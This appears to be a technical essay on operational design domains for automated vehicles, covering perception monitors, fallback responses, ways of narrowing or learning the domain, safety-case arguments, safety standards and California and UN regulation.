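One remedy is for the car to respond only after more than one alarm in a row. If it requires three, and the frames are independent, it responds to 0.95³, or 86%, of the doubtful scenes, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01³, or one in a million. Almost 99% of the responses would then be justified.

Most of this improvement depends on the independence assumption. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause, such as a dirty lens or an unusual but harmless building front, those alarms continue through all three frames, and only about 8% of the responses are justified. That is much better than 0.94% but far below 99%.

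Groß and colleagues tested whether combining successive images of a traffic sign reduces classification errors. Their network misclassified 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over all the images of a sign so far reduced the average error rate to 5.57%, and by the tenth image the rate was 3.69%. Part of the decrease towards the tenth image occurs because the sign appears larger as the car approaches, which also makes single images easier to classify.

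A car also needs an uncertainty estimate for the combined result. Groß and colleagues compared three simple rules for estimates u₁ to u_n from successive images:

- The naive rule multiplies them, u₁ × … × u_n, which assumes independent errors.
- The opportune rule takes the smallest, which favours any estimate that happens to be too low.
- The worst-case rule takes the largest, which makes the car overly cautious.

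The vote over ten images is wrong about once in 27 cases. Multiplying ten error rates of 7.89% gives a much lower figure, roughly one in 100 billion, because it wrongly treats the errors as independent. The researchers therefore gave the wrapper's decision tree extra information, such as the share of earlier outputs that agree with the current vote. This version performed best overall. In 65.9% of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the chance of error.

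The gain was smaller for missed road users. With four frames instead of one, TRIM's false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 82% to 76%. The frames were half a second apart, so four span 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. The car can use frames from before the alarm, but those frames won't show a hazard that has just appeared.

### The monitor's own domain

An uncertainty estimate is reliable only for some inputs. Sicking and colleagues therefore say that developers should specify an ODD for the uncertainty estimator as well as for the model. The estimator's ODD should usually be wider, because the estimator has to work where the model begins to fail. They recommend describing its limits in words, such as a range of lighting conditions, and then checking those limits against examples collected inside the ODD, outside it and near its boundary.

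Like any ODD, this specification leaves out unnamed differences between images, so a monitor can fail inside its written domain. In the runway experiment, the box monitor caught 20% of the errors on ordinary images but only 6% under the strongest noise, when the network was wrong on 82% of images. The noise disturbed the internal values that the monitor needed. Even without deliberate damage to the images, the AUROC of the best TRIM monitor fell from 0.736 on its tuning scenes to 0.704 on new scenes from the same dataset.

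Every learned monitor has its own domain. Developers could add a second one to check whether the first is inside its domain, but the second would need the same check, and so would any learned monitor added after it.

Engineers can end it in practice with a component they can verify without relying on a sample of images. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify ODD monitors with fixed rules in this way. Another example is a rule that slows the car whenever a sensor stops sending data. These components cover only problems that someone has named, so learned monitors are still needed for the rest.

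A learned monitor can still help if it fails in different situations from the model. The three runway monitors failed in partly different situations from one another. The shares of errors they rejected individually add up to 63%, and together they rejected 48%, so the errors they caught overlapped only in part.

### Slowing down or using another sensor

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to decide before deployment what the system will do immediately after an alarm. Developers can compare the expected loss of each action to help them choose. In the base-rate example, there are about 105 false alarms for every true one, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if driving on through a doubtful scene is, on average, more than 105 times as bad as a needless stop. If one doubtful scene in 100 would lead to a crash, the crash has to be more than about 10,500 times as bad as a needless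 stop. Milder responses have a lower threshold but prevent less harm.

Slowing down is often the least disruptive response. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 10 metres from 30 km/h. A slower car also collects more frames of the uncertain object before reaching it.

The main drawbacks of slowing down are longer trips and the risk that a driver behind does not expect it. With 36 false alarms an hour and five seconds of slow driving after each, the car would drive unnecessarily slowly for three minutes of every hour. If the monitor for missed road users were set to detect 95% of them, it would flag 79% of all frames, and the car would hardly ever drive at normal speed. Slowing down may also not be enough, as happened with the Waymo car on the flooded road in San Antonio.

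A second sensor can provide information that the first one lacks, such as a lane line that glare hides from the camera. But the car needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, it overlooks fewer people but also reacts to both sensors' false detections. Requiring both to agree reduces needless stops, but the car then overlooks more people.

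The benefit also depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.25% of pedestrians. But if parked vehicles hide 2% of pedestrians from both sensors, both will miss at least 2%. Yatbaz and colleagues also note that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective.

### Asking remote staff

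A person in an operations centre can look at the car's images and confirm its choice or suggest a path. This works well when the car has already slowed or stopped, for example at unexpected roadworks, but poorly in a fast emergency. At 50 km/h a car travels 139 metres in ten seconds, so it can't drive on normally while it waits for an answer.

Remote staff also depend largely on the car's own sensors. If glare has turned the camera image white, remote staff see a white image too. A car that has detected nothing unusual sends no request, so remote staff cannot correct its errors unless they happen to be watching.

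The greatest operational problem is many cars asking for help at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks once every two hours, and each request takes one minute of work, the 500 requests an hour keep about eight people busy. A staff of 12 can handle 720 requests an hour, which should normally be enough. But if a power cut makes every car ask four times an hour, the staff receive 4,000 requests an hour, and after 30 minutes 1,640 of them are waiting. A car that asks at that point would wait more than two hours if the staff answered requests in order.

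These numbers are invented, but the mechanism resembles the one behind Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut. An operator can keep reserve staff, who are idle on most days, or answer identical requests together. It can also let the cars make more decisions themselves, as Waymo chose to do, but then people check fewer of those decisions.

### Stopping

If slowing down, checking other sensors and contacting remote staff do not resolve the uncertainty, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Stopping in a car park or on a quiet street may delay the trip by a few minutes. On a freeway, a stopped car can become a hazard because other drivers approach at high speed and may notice it late. The hard shoulder is safer than a live lane, but the car has to find it and change lanes using the same sensors and software that may be unreliable.

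A stopped car can also block buses and ambulances at a junction. If a shared cause stops many cars in one district, they can block each other and the staff sent to move them. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem. An operator therefore has to limit how many of its cars can stop for the same reason, for example by routing new trips around an area as soon as several cars there have raised the same alarm.

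## Narrowing, splitting or relearning the domain

Monitors and fallback responses deal with uncertainty inside the ODD but leave its boundary unchanged. Engineers could instead move the boundary until the whole ODD lies inside the system's competence region, so that the system performs well anywhere in the domain. They can try narrowing the domain, splitting it into small parts and approving each separately, or deriving it from data.

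### Narrowing the domain

A smaller domain is easier to defend in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* points out that the ODD limits what the safety case has to cover by restricting where the system is valid. But engineers then have to show that the vehicle will not leave the ODD.

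Limits set in advance cannot reflect a fault that develops during a trip. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, therefore proposed shrinking the domain during the drive to match what the car can still do. As Nolte and colleagues describe the design, health monitors check the car's components, and a manager program uses the results to work out the current restrictions. Another program checks whether the car is within them, and a supervisor then selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

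Suppose a lidar fault cuts the distance at which a car can detect a stationary object to 50 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the highest speed v from which it can stop in time satisfies

0.5v + v²/12 = 50

which gives 21.7 m/s, or 78 km/h. The car could continue on city streets but would have to leave a fast freeway. Mut, Sauter and colleagues, in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, make a similar proposal for a car with weakened brakes, which could lower its maximum speed or keep a longer distance from other vehicles instead of stopping somewhere dangerous. It would have to find suitable new limits in real time, and if it found none, it might still have to stop.

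Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a working proof of concept. But Nolte and colleagues note that the 2018 paper left open how the driving software should use the restrictions when making decisions. They want a car to plan within its remaining capabilities, but because such planning can take seconds, they also want a separate, faster fallback. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) adds that the capabilities a car needs after a fault depend on whether it must keep driving or only reach a minimal risk condition.

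These proposals work best for faults that a health monitor can detect. If a network never learned to read a certain sign, the camera, computer and software may all be working normally, so nothing triggers a restriction.

### Many small domains

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, proposed dividing an ODD into small domains called micro-ODDs. Their main example is the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front. They start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules based on physics. The rule for following distance assumes that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating:

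d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the car behind and the vehicle in front, ρ is the reaction time and a is the acceleration of the car behind. The car behind can brake at b or harder, and the vehicle in front can brake at B at most. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for cases where the two would collide partway through braking.

In their example, both vehicles travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.3g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a good road, with b = 0.6g and B = 1g, the distance in metres is

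12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5

If the car behind is on ice and can brake at only 0.05g, the distance is 695 metres. A single domain that includes both roads would require that distance everywhere, which no one would accept on a dry summer day. With two smaller domains, the car can keep 40.5 metres on the good road and 695 metres on the ice, and engineers can prove that each distance is sufficient under the assumptions of its domain. They can also test the worst case of each domain on a track.

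The car may still select the wrong domain. If it selects the dry-road domain on an icy road, it leaves about 40 metres where it needs 695. Koopman and colleagues suggest using prior expectations to make the selection. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow down sharply because a child may follow. Near freezing point, it should allow for ice on a bridge even if it has detected none. They leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

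Their proofs concern braking, for which an equation exists. No comparable equation predicts whether a network will detect a pedestrian, so engineers would need test results for each small domain. By the rule of three, showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians requires testing it on about 300 independent pedestrians without a miss. Testing 1,000 small domains this way would require about 300,000 pedestrians, and enough examples would be hardest to collect in the rarest domains.

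### A domain derived from data

Christensen and colleagues construct the domain from recorded situations. In outline, their method has five steps:

1. **Anchor points.** Engineers describe each recorded situation with numbers, such as speed and temperature, and scale these to similar ranges. They set some recordings aside for the last step and remove near-duplicates from the rest. The remaining situations are the anchor points x₁, …, x_N.
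2. **Local affinity.** Each anchor gives nearby situations a score between 0 and 1. With one number per situation, the score is αᵢ(x) = exp[−(x − xᵢ)²/(2wᵢ²)]. It is 1 at the anchor and falls with distance. The software sets the width wᵢ from the spacing of the anchors, and an isolated anchor gets a smaller width, so a single stray recording admits little.
3. **Combined affinity.** The software combines the scores as α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).
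4. **Known outside points.** Engineers may also have situations that they know to be outside the domain, and they choose a maximum affinity ξ for these. If one exceeds ξ, the software reduces the width of the anchor that contributes most to its score. It repeats this until every known outside point is at or below ξ.
5. **Threshold.** A situation is inside the domain if α(x) ≥ ζ, where ζ is larger than ξ. Engineers decide what share of valid situations they are willing to exclude by mistake, and the recordings set aside determine ζ. With 999 recordings and a limit of 1%, ζ is the tenth-lowest affinity among them.

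Suppose the only number is rainfall, with 0 for dry weather and 1 for heavy rain, and the only anchors are at 0 and 1. Let both widths be 0.2 and the threshold 0.5. These values are illustrative. In moderate rain, at x = 0.5, each anchor contributes exp(−0.25/0.08), or 0.044, so

α(0.5) = 1 − (1 − 0.044)² ≈ 0.09

At x = 0.1, the nearer anchor contributes 0.88 and the other almost nothing, so the combined affinity is 0.88. Light rain is inside the domain and moderate rain is outside it, although a written range from the minimum to the maximum would include both.

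Now suppose that engineers know x = 0.2 to be outside and set ξ to 0.3. The affinity there is 0.61, which is above ξ, so the software has to narrow the anchor at 0. If it halves w² each time, the affinity falls to 0.37 and then to 0.14, where the software stops. The domain around this anchor now ends at a distance of 0.12 instead of 0.24. The narrowing is the same in both directions, so if the quantity could also be negative, as temperature can, the domain would also lose points at the same distance on the other side, even though nothing had gone wrong there.

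Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on invented domains whose boundaries they knew. With 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, its estimate of a banana-shaped domain overlapped the true shape by 78%, measured as the area the two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. The convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the anchors, overlapped it by 34%. But in a five-dimensional test, the method with the same threshold wrongly included 86% of the points outside the true domain. The threshold therefore has to be set from data, especially since a driving domain may need many more than five dimensions.

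Their real use case is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, not a driving system. They used recorded states of the system, with 622,110 anchors for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part, and set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of situations like those recorded. More than 99% of the test points the method admitted were in the system's known ODD. But it admitted only 59% of the points that belonged to the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either.

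In another test, the researchers declared close encounters outside the domain, meaning those with aircraft within 300 feet of each other vertically and within eight seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 55% of new points from this region. The kernel method admitted 4.2% when given no known outside points and 0.55% when given some. All these tests compare one domain with another and do not measure whether a learned model gives correct outputs inside the derived domain.

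### Learning where a detector is reliable

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, started from a detector's errors. They ran YOLOv5, a widely available object detector, on street images from the BDD100K dataset and recorded whether it missed an object in each image. They described each image by its weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and sharpness.

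Their software sorts these conditions into groups, each with a typical example p. An image with conditions o belongs to a group to the degree

μ(o) = 1/(1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

where ‖o − p‖ is the distance between the two sets of conditions and σ measures the group's spread. The degree is 1 at the typical example and 0.5 at a distance of σ. This kind of gradual membership is called fuzzy. The software processes one image at a time, adds it to a matching group or starts a new one, and learns a rule for each group that predicts whether the detector will make an error.

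The software formed ten groups from 6,127 training images and linked two of the groups to unreliable detection. One was city streets on clear nights with very low brightness and contrast, and the other was city streets on overcast days with particular values of brightness and contrast. The researchers then wrote an ODD in the style of ISO 34503 that excluded both groups. Of the 2,626 validation images, 87% were inside this ODD.

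An engineer can read and question such a domain, which is an advantage over a list of network values. But the detector was not reliable inside it. The published figures imply that it missed at least one object in 40% to 47% of the validation images there. The figures should imply the same error rate for every monitor tested, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

Salvi and colleagues also used the learned rules as a monitor inside the new domain and compared this monitor with other methods. The table shows the results for hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car in the region ahead. The percentages of misses caught are calculated from the published results.

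| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

The fuzzy monitor interrupted the detector least often, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. This contradicts the abstract's claim that it increased safety more than the other monitors. Salvi and colleagues argue that the new ODD had already removed most of the danger, which left little for a monitor to improve. Only about 9 to 13 images contained a hazardous miss, too few to rank the monitors reliably, but nothing in the table shows that the fuzzy monitor made the car safer.

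### Conditions that the car cannot detect in time

A boundary is useful only if the car can detect which side it is on. Koopman and colleagues make this a criterion for splitting a domain, and suggest that a car might occasionally have to test its brakes to check that they still perform as expected. A weather service can report average conditions along a road, but stopping depends on the patch of road under each tyre. A car that detects ice only after driving onto it at 90 km/h, and can then brake at 0.05g, needs 637 metres to stop.

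A car can use earlier signs to predict whether it is about to leave its domain. *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* presents monitors that do this from a sequence of observations. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how developers can train such a monitor in simulation. They judge each simulated run by a specification that may refer to events the system cannot observe. A decision tree then learns to recognise the problem from the available signals. For example, the specification could refer to ice that the car cannot detect, and the tree might learn that ice often follows rain and falling temperatures.

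This depends on the hazard giving a sign, and on the simulator reproducing the link between the two. A child hidden between parked cars may give no sign. The car then has to drive slowly past every row of parked cars or accept some risk.

### Nearby data and correct outputs

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their domain shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, so unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings stay inside it. For example, the detectors tested by Li and colleagues missed children more often than adults. Adding recordings of children would immediately raise the affinity of such scenes, even if nobody retrained the detector.

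Engineers could estimate the competence region by using only situations that the model handled correctly as anchors, and its errors as known outside points. This should work if errors cluster in measured conditions, such as low light, but it works badly if correct and incorrect outputs occur under the same measured conditions. For example, two pedestrians on the same street, in the same light and rain, may differ only in posture. If the detector finds one and misses the other, the same point is both an anchor and an outside point, which the kernel method does not allow. Engineers would have to exclude both, keep both, or add posture to the description.

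In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, rejecting images outside the ODD hardly lowered the error rate, which suggests that measured conditions can be poor predictors of a network's errors. Engineers might do better by fitting a boundary based on the same few conditions to the network's errors, but it could not separate images that differ only in other ways.

### What exclusions cost

Every excluded condition makes the service less useful, and it affects a larger share of trips than of streets. If 1% of street sections are outside the domain at any moment, independently of one another, a route with 30 sections has a 26% chance of including at least one. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 kept its driverless cars out of closed freeway lanes but also ended every driverless freeway trip. Passengers who then travel with a human driver may face a higher risk if the driverless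 car would have been safer in those conditions.

Exclusions also create more boundaries to cross. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and is guided through by a remote operator. If the connection fails while the car is among the workers, the operator cannot control it, and the ADS may be unable to stop it properly because the ADS is outside its ODD. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe when another vehicle was following. The 2026 paper proposes that the car should operate, with or without remote help, only where it can still manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition.

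Small domains can reduce these drawbacks because the car doesn't have to avoid difficult conditions entirely. Koopman and colleagues suggest starting with a car that drives below 20 km/h in many situations, then allowing higher speeds in one small domain at a time as engineers validate them. Customers would still have longer trips wherever the low limit applies, since 10 kilometres takes 30 minutes at 20 km/h and 12 minutes at 50 km/h.

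An exclusion should remove enough errors to justify shrinking the domain. The domain that Salvi and colleagues learned excluded 13% of the validation images, but the detector still missed something in at least four of every ten images. Excluding a known weakness, such as snow-covered roads, could remove many more errors for the same reduction in the domain.

### Boundaries redrawn after each failure

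The most serious objection is that engineers can give a car a perfect record by narrowing its domain after each failure to exclude the conditions in which it failed. That record is not evidence of how the car will perform on its next trip, because the engineers chose the boundary to produce it.

Suppose a detector makes errors on 10% of images, for reasons unrelated to any condition the engineers record. They sort 1,000 test images into 100 groups of ten and exclude every group that contains an error. Each group has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no errors, so about 35 groups remain. The detector handled all 350 remaining images correctly, and a careless use of the rule of three would put its error rate below 0.9%, but it will still make errors on 10% of new images from the same 35 groups.

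Heavy tails cause the same problem on the road. In Koopman's hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, excluding every kind found in testing would leave the rate of surprises almost unchanged. Christensen and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their points known to lie outside the domain constrain it only where someone has observed them. Waymo's experience with floods also fits. The company narrowed its approved scope in April 2026, but its cars entered flooded streets again in May.

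Engineers can redraw a domain's boundary in response to a failure and still use it to predict errors if they base it on an explanation that applies beyond the cases already seen. For example, they might find that a camera collects too little light on dark streets. If they then exclude all streets below a certain brightness, they also exclude streets where nothing has gone wrong yet, and they predict more errors on the excluded streets than elsewhere.

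The engineers can test this by fixing the boundary and then collecting new images on both sides of it. In the example with random errors, 350 new images from the remaining groups would contain about 35 errors, which would show that the exclusions had achieved nothing. If darkness caused most of the errors, the new images from brighter streets would contain few. If the engineers move the boundary again because of these results, they will need another set of new images to test it.

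## Whether staying inside the domain shows that the system is safe

People often describe the ODD as the region where an ADS is safe. Kaiser, Hiller and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains*, define it by the roads and conditions in which a function is "safe to operate". *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) likewise treats the task as defining a safe domain. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS gives its introduction, *Operational Design Domain*, the subheading "Narrow frame provides safety". SAE International's definition covers only what the designers intended, so the step from "inside the ODD" to "safe" needs an argument. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

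1. The system drives only inside its ODD and leaves it safely when it has to.
2. The ODD description names every condition that matters for safety.
3. The training and test data represent the ODD.
4. Performance on those data also holds for situations inside the ODD that nobody sampled.

Therefore, the residual risk in operation is acceptable. This conclusion also assumes that the measured performance is good enough, which depends on how much risk society will accept.

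The premises do not have to be perfectly true. Let S be driving that the test data represent, U driving inside the ODD that they do not represent, and O driving outside the ODD. If r is the rate of harmful events per mile in each, the total rate is

R = P(S) × r_S + P(U) × r_U + P(O) × r_O

The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of driving | Share of miles | Harmful events in such driving | Contribution per million miles of all driving |
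| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S: inside and represented | 99.49% | One per 10 million miles | 0.10 |
| U: inside but not represented | 0.5% | One per 100,000 miles | 0.05 |
| O: outside | 0.01% | One per 1,000 miles | 0.10 |

The total is 0.25 events per million miles, or one every 4 million miles. Tests measure only the first row, so they would give a rate of one every 10 million miles. The last row stays small if premise 1 holds, and the middle row stays small if the other three premises hold.

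### Staying inside and leaving safely

A safety case limited to the ODD says nothing about a car that has left it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, therefore presents four general strategies for preventing exits. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish project that produced them, describes the strategies as follows:

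- Engineers build the limit into the feature. A system that cannot exceed 60 km/h needs no check on this during the trip.
- The system checks a condition before it accepts a trip or takes over from a driver.
- Engineers define a condition statically, for example by fixing the permitted roads on a map.
- The system measures the condition with its sensors while driving.

The first and third strategies are the most dependable because they involve things that rarely change. The service area in Waymo's ODD can be stored in a map, but snow on the road changes too often for that, so the car needs a forecast before it leaves and sensors during the trip.

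An automated driving system can measure a condition wrongly without detecting the error. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines an automated lorry that travels between depots and whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. To leave the ODD safely, the lorry must first classify the weather correctly and then determine that it is outside the ODD. If it classifies heavy snow as light, it wrongly determines that it is still inside and never begins a manoeuvre to stop.

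Restricting a vehicle to a fixed map cannot prevent every exit from its ODD. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the state's draft rules, notes that police or road authorities may divert a heavy lorry onto a route outside its ODD. The lorry may then have to move to a minimal risk condition.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) defend the first premise in the same way in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. They treat the minimal risk condition as a means of staying within the ODD and propose a hierarchy of such conditions, since a damaged vehicle may be unable to reach the best one. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) later concede in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* that a car will sometimes end up outside its ODD despite all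 these efforts. They expect this residual risk to shrink with evidence from operation but never to disappear.

The first premise is therefore well supported for speed and place but less so for weather and road surface. Even if it were entirely true, the school bus violations and the failures to detect pedestrians at night described earlier would still have happened, because they occurred under permitted conditions.

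### Naming every condition

Requirements, tests and the safety case all depend on the written ODD, which is why Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) call an inadequate definition a major safety concern for the whole development. Standard vocabularies such as ISO 34503 help engineers remember conditions they might otherwise omit. According to Warg's report, engineers who base their model of the operating conditions on representative data can argue that the model is complete enough.

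This support is partly circular because engineers need a list of conditions to check whether data are representative, but here they would use representative data to show that the list is complete. Neither check would reveal a condition that was missing from both the data and the list.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd look for such weaknesses by asking three questions about each claim in a safety case. They adopt the method from earlier work on safety arguments:

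- **Context:** are the assumptions about the system's setting valid?
- **Evidence:** is it trustworthy and relevant to the claim?
- **Inference:** does the conclusion follow from the evidence?

Burton and Herd find the second premise poorly supported for a network that recognises pedestrians. A vocabulary describes the domain only in words, and engineers do not fully understand what can count as a pedestrian. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The system then no longer needs a complete definition of "pedestrian" to avoid a collision, although it may still need to know what an object is to predict its movement. They also suggest restricting the environment further and continuing observation during operation.

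Another reply is to list outcomes instead of conditions. Warg's project proposed a quantitative risk norm, which sets a maximum acceptable frequency for outcomes at each level of severity. Engineers sort all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and add a type for everything else. This last type makes the list complete by definition, even if nobody has thought of every cause.

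Suppose the budget for collisions with pedestrians allows, per billion kilometres, one death, four serious injuries and 20 light injuries. Suppose also that 5% of such collisions are fatal, 25% cause a serious injury and 70% a light one. The permitted number of collisions is the smallest of

1/0.05 = 20, 4/0.25 = 16 and 20/0.70 ≈ 29

The safety goal is therefore at most 16 collisions per billion kilometres, and serious injuries determine the limit.

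With such a norm, developers can state the goals of the safety case without listing every dangerous condition. But they still have to show that the cars meet the limit of 16, and their estimate may leave out collisions caused by unlisted conditions. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren propose using crash statistics and separately collected data on how often events occur. They accept that some rare events have not happened yet and so appear in neither source.

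### Whether the data represent the domain

To support the third premise, Burton and Herd ask for a policy for selecting data, checks that conditions are balanced, and an analysis of coverage. They also want developers to show that the labels are accurate, that the recordings come from suitable places, and that the training and test sets are independent.

Burton and Herd see the main weakness in the context. A test result depends on the mix of inputs, as with the night-time miss rates, and nobody knows the exact mix for a city. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap. Reweighting can narrow this gap only for conditions that developers have measured.

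A precise statistical estimate does not show that the system is safe either. If a detector misses 400 of 40,000 test pedestrians, its miss rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 1.1%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it is valid only for the population the sample represents. If all 40,000 people had bare faces, the interval does not apply to people in masks. Burton and Herd separate these kinds of uncertainty on a scale. The lower levels cover randomness and the precision of an estimate, and the upper levels cover how complete the evidence is and whether anyone understands the structure that produced it. Engineers can usually put numbers on the lower levels, but they have to judge the top level qualitatively.

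The best reply comes from Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, who want operators to collect driving data from the fleet continuously and use them to confirm or reject the assumptions made during design. This should reveal errors in estimates of how often known situations occur, and it may reveal new situations. However, the cars have to be in service before anyone can fully check whether the earlier data represented their domain. The three researchers leave some questions open, including how such data collection affects safety.

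### Situations that nobody sampled

Engineers usually support the fourth premise with good results on a separate test set. They can sometimes also prove mathematically that a network's output stays the same for every image that differs from a given one by less than a set amount. According to Burton and Herd, such proofs are hard to scale to large networks and cover only a small part of the possible inputs. For example, a proof that covers slightly noisier versions of a photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the same pedestrian in a different posture.

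If performance might not hold for unfamiliar inputs, the car could try to detect them and reject the output. Burton and Herd find that this defence raises all three of their questions. The context is doubtful because engineers cannot define "unfamiliar" precisely without first defining the domain. The evidence is limited because unfamiliar inputs are rare, which makes the detector hard to test. The inference is uncertain because the number of failures caused by unfamiliar inputs may be unknown. The runway and photograph experiments described earlier support this last doubt, since networks made many of their errors on familiar inputs.

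Burton and Herd propose restricting the system first and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates. They think a convincing safety case may be possible if engineers understand the system well, even though its environment and task are uncertain, or if they do not fully understand the network but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument for low residual risk "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies".

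A driverless taxi that uses neural networks in a busy city seems to belong to this last group. That judgement dates from 2023, but in 2025 Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren still described safety cases for complex systems with learned components as an open challenge. Both judgements concern what engineers can demonstrate in advance, so a car may be safe even if nobody can yet show convincingly that it is.

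### What the safety standards require beyond the boundary

Three standards deal with the risk that remains inside the ODD. The first, ISO 21448, addresses hazards that occur when every component works as designed but the design is inadequate. Burton and Herd give the example of a network that fails on an input absent from its training and test data. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes such a weakness. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

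| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous | Low sun on a wet road, which made the detector fail in tests | A person leaning on a stop sign, before anyone has tested it |
| Not hazardous | An ordinary crossing in daylight | An unusual vehicle that the system would handle correctly |

Developers search for scenarios in the upper right cell. When they find one, they can improve the system, restrict its use or show that the risk is low enough. They also have to set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum accident rate, and show that the remaining unknown hazardous scenarios do not push the system above it. Every scenario in the table can lie inside the ODD.

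The second, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to artificial intelligence. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, and developers following it have to specify, collect, label, verify and maintain their datasets. These activities directly support the third premise but cannot prove it.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by what is now UL Standards & Engagement, covers the whole safety case. Koopman led its development. The standard requires developers to keep checking their claims with safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. If a company claims that its cars recognise closed freeway lanes, for example, each entry into such a lane counts against the claim, even if no one is hurt.

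None of the three sets a single accident rate that every system must meet. The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it leaves manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they used.

### What regulators do with the domain

California uses the ODD to decide where a company may test and operate. Its new rules, which took effect in stages from 28 April 2026, keep this system but require more evidence. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for commercial deployment. In each phase, they must complete 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. They must also prepare a structured safety case.

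The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires the test miles with a driver to extend "throughout the intended operational design domain". But 50,000 miles cannot thoroughly cover a domain as broad as Waymo's. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed freeway lane, 50,000 miles spread evenly across the domain would include only five such miles. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that lorry developers may count up to 400,000 miles from elsewhere if the ODD there was comparable and equivalent safety data support them. The Lyft and nuScenes examples show the difficulty with such a rule, because two places can have the same written conditions and still produce different sensor data.

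*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, explains that the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV may bring in outside experts to help evaluate it. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. Companies submit a description of how their evidence supports the case, but not all the evidence. The DMV can check the reasoning from this description, but it has to request further information to check the underlying results. The DMV approved Waymo's current ODD five months before it adopted these rules.

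The DMV can also restrict a company's operation by location, speed, weather or fleet size. The freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars is a restriction on location. The April rules may change. Covington reported in May that a trade union planned to challenge them in court.

European rules also limit systems to their domain and require separate evidence that they are safe inside it. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive by themselves on motorways and requires them to recognise when they are about to leave their permitted conditions. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The proposed regulation is based on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

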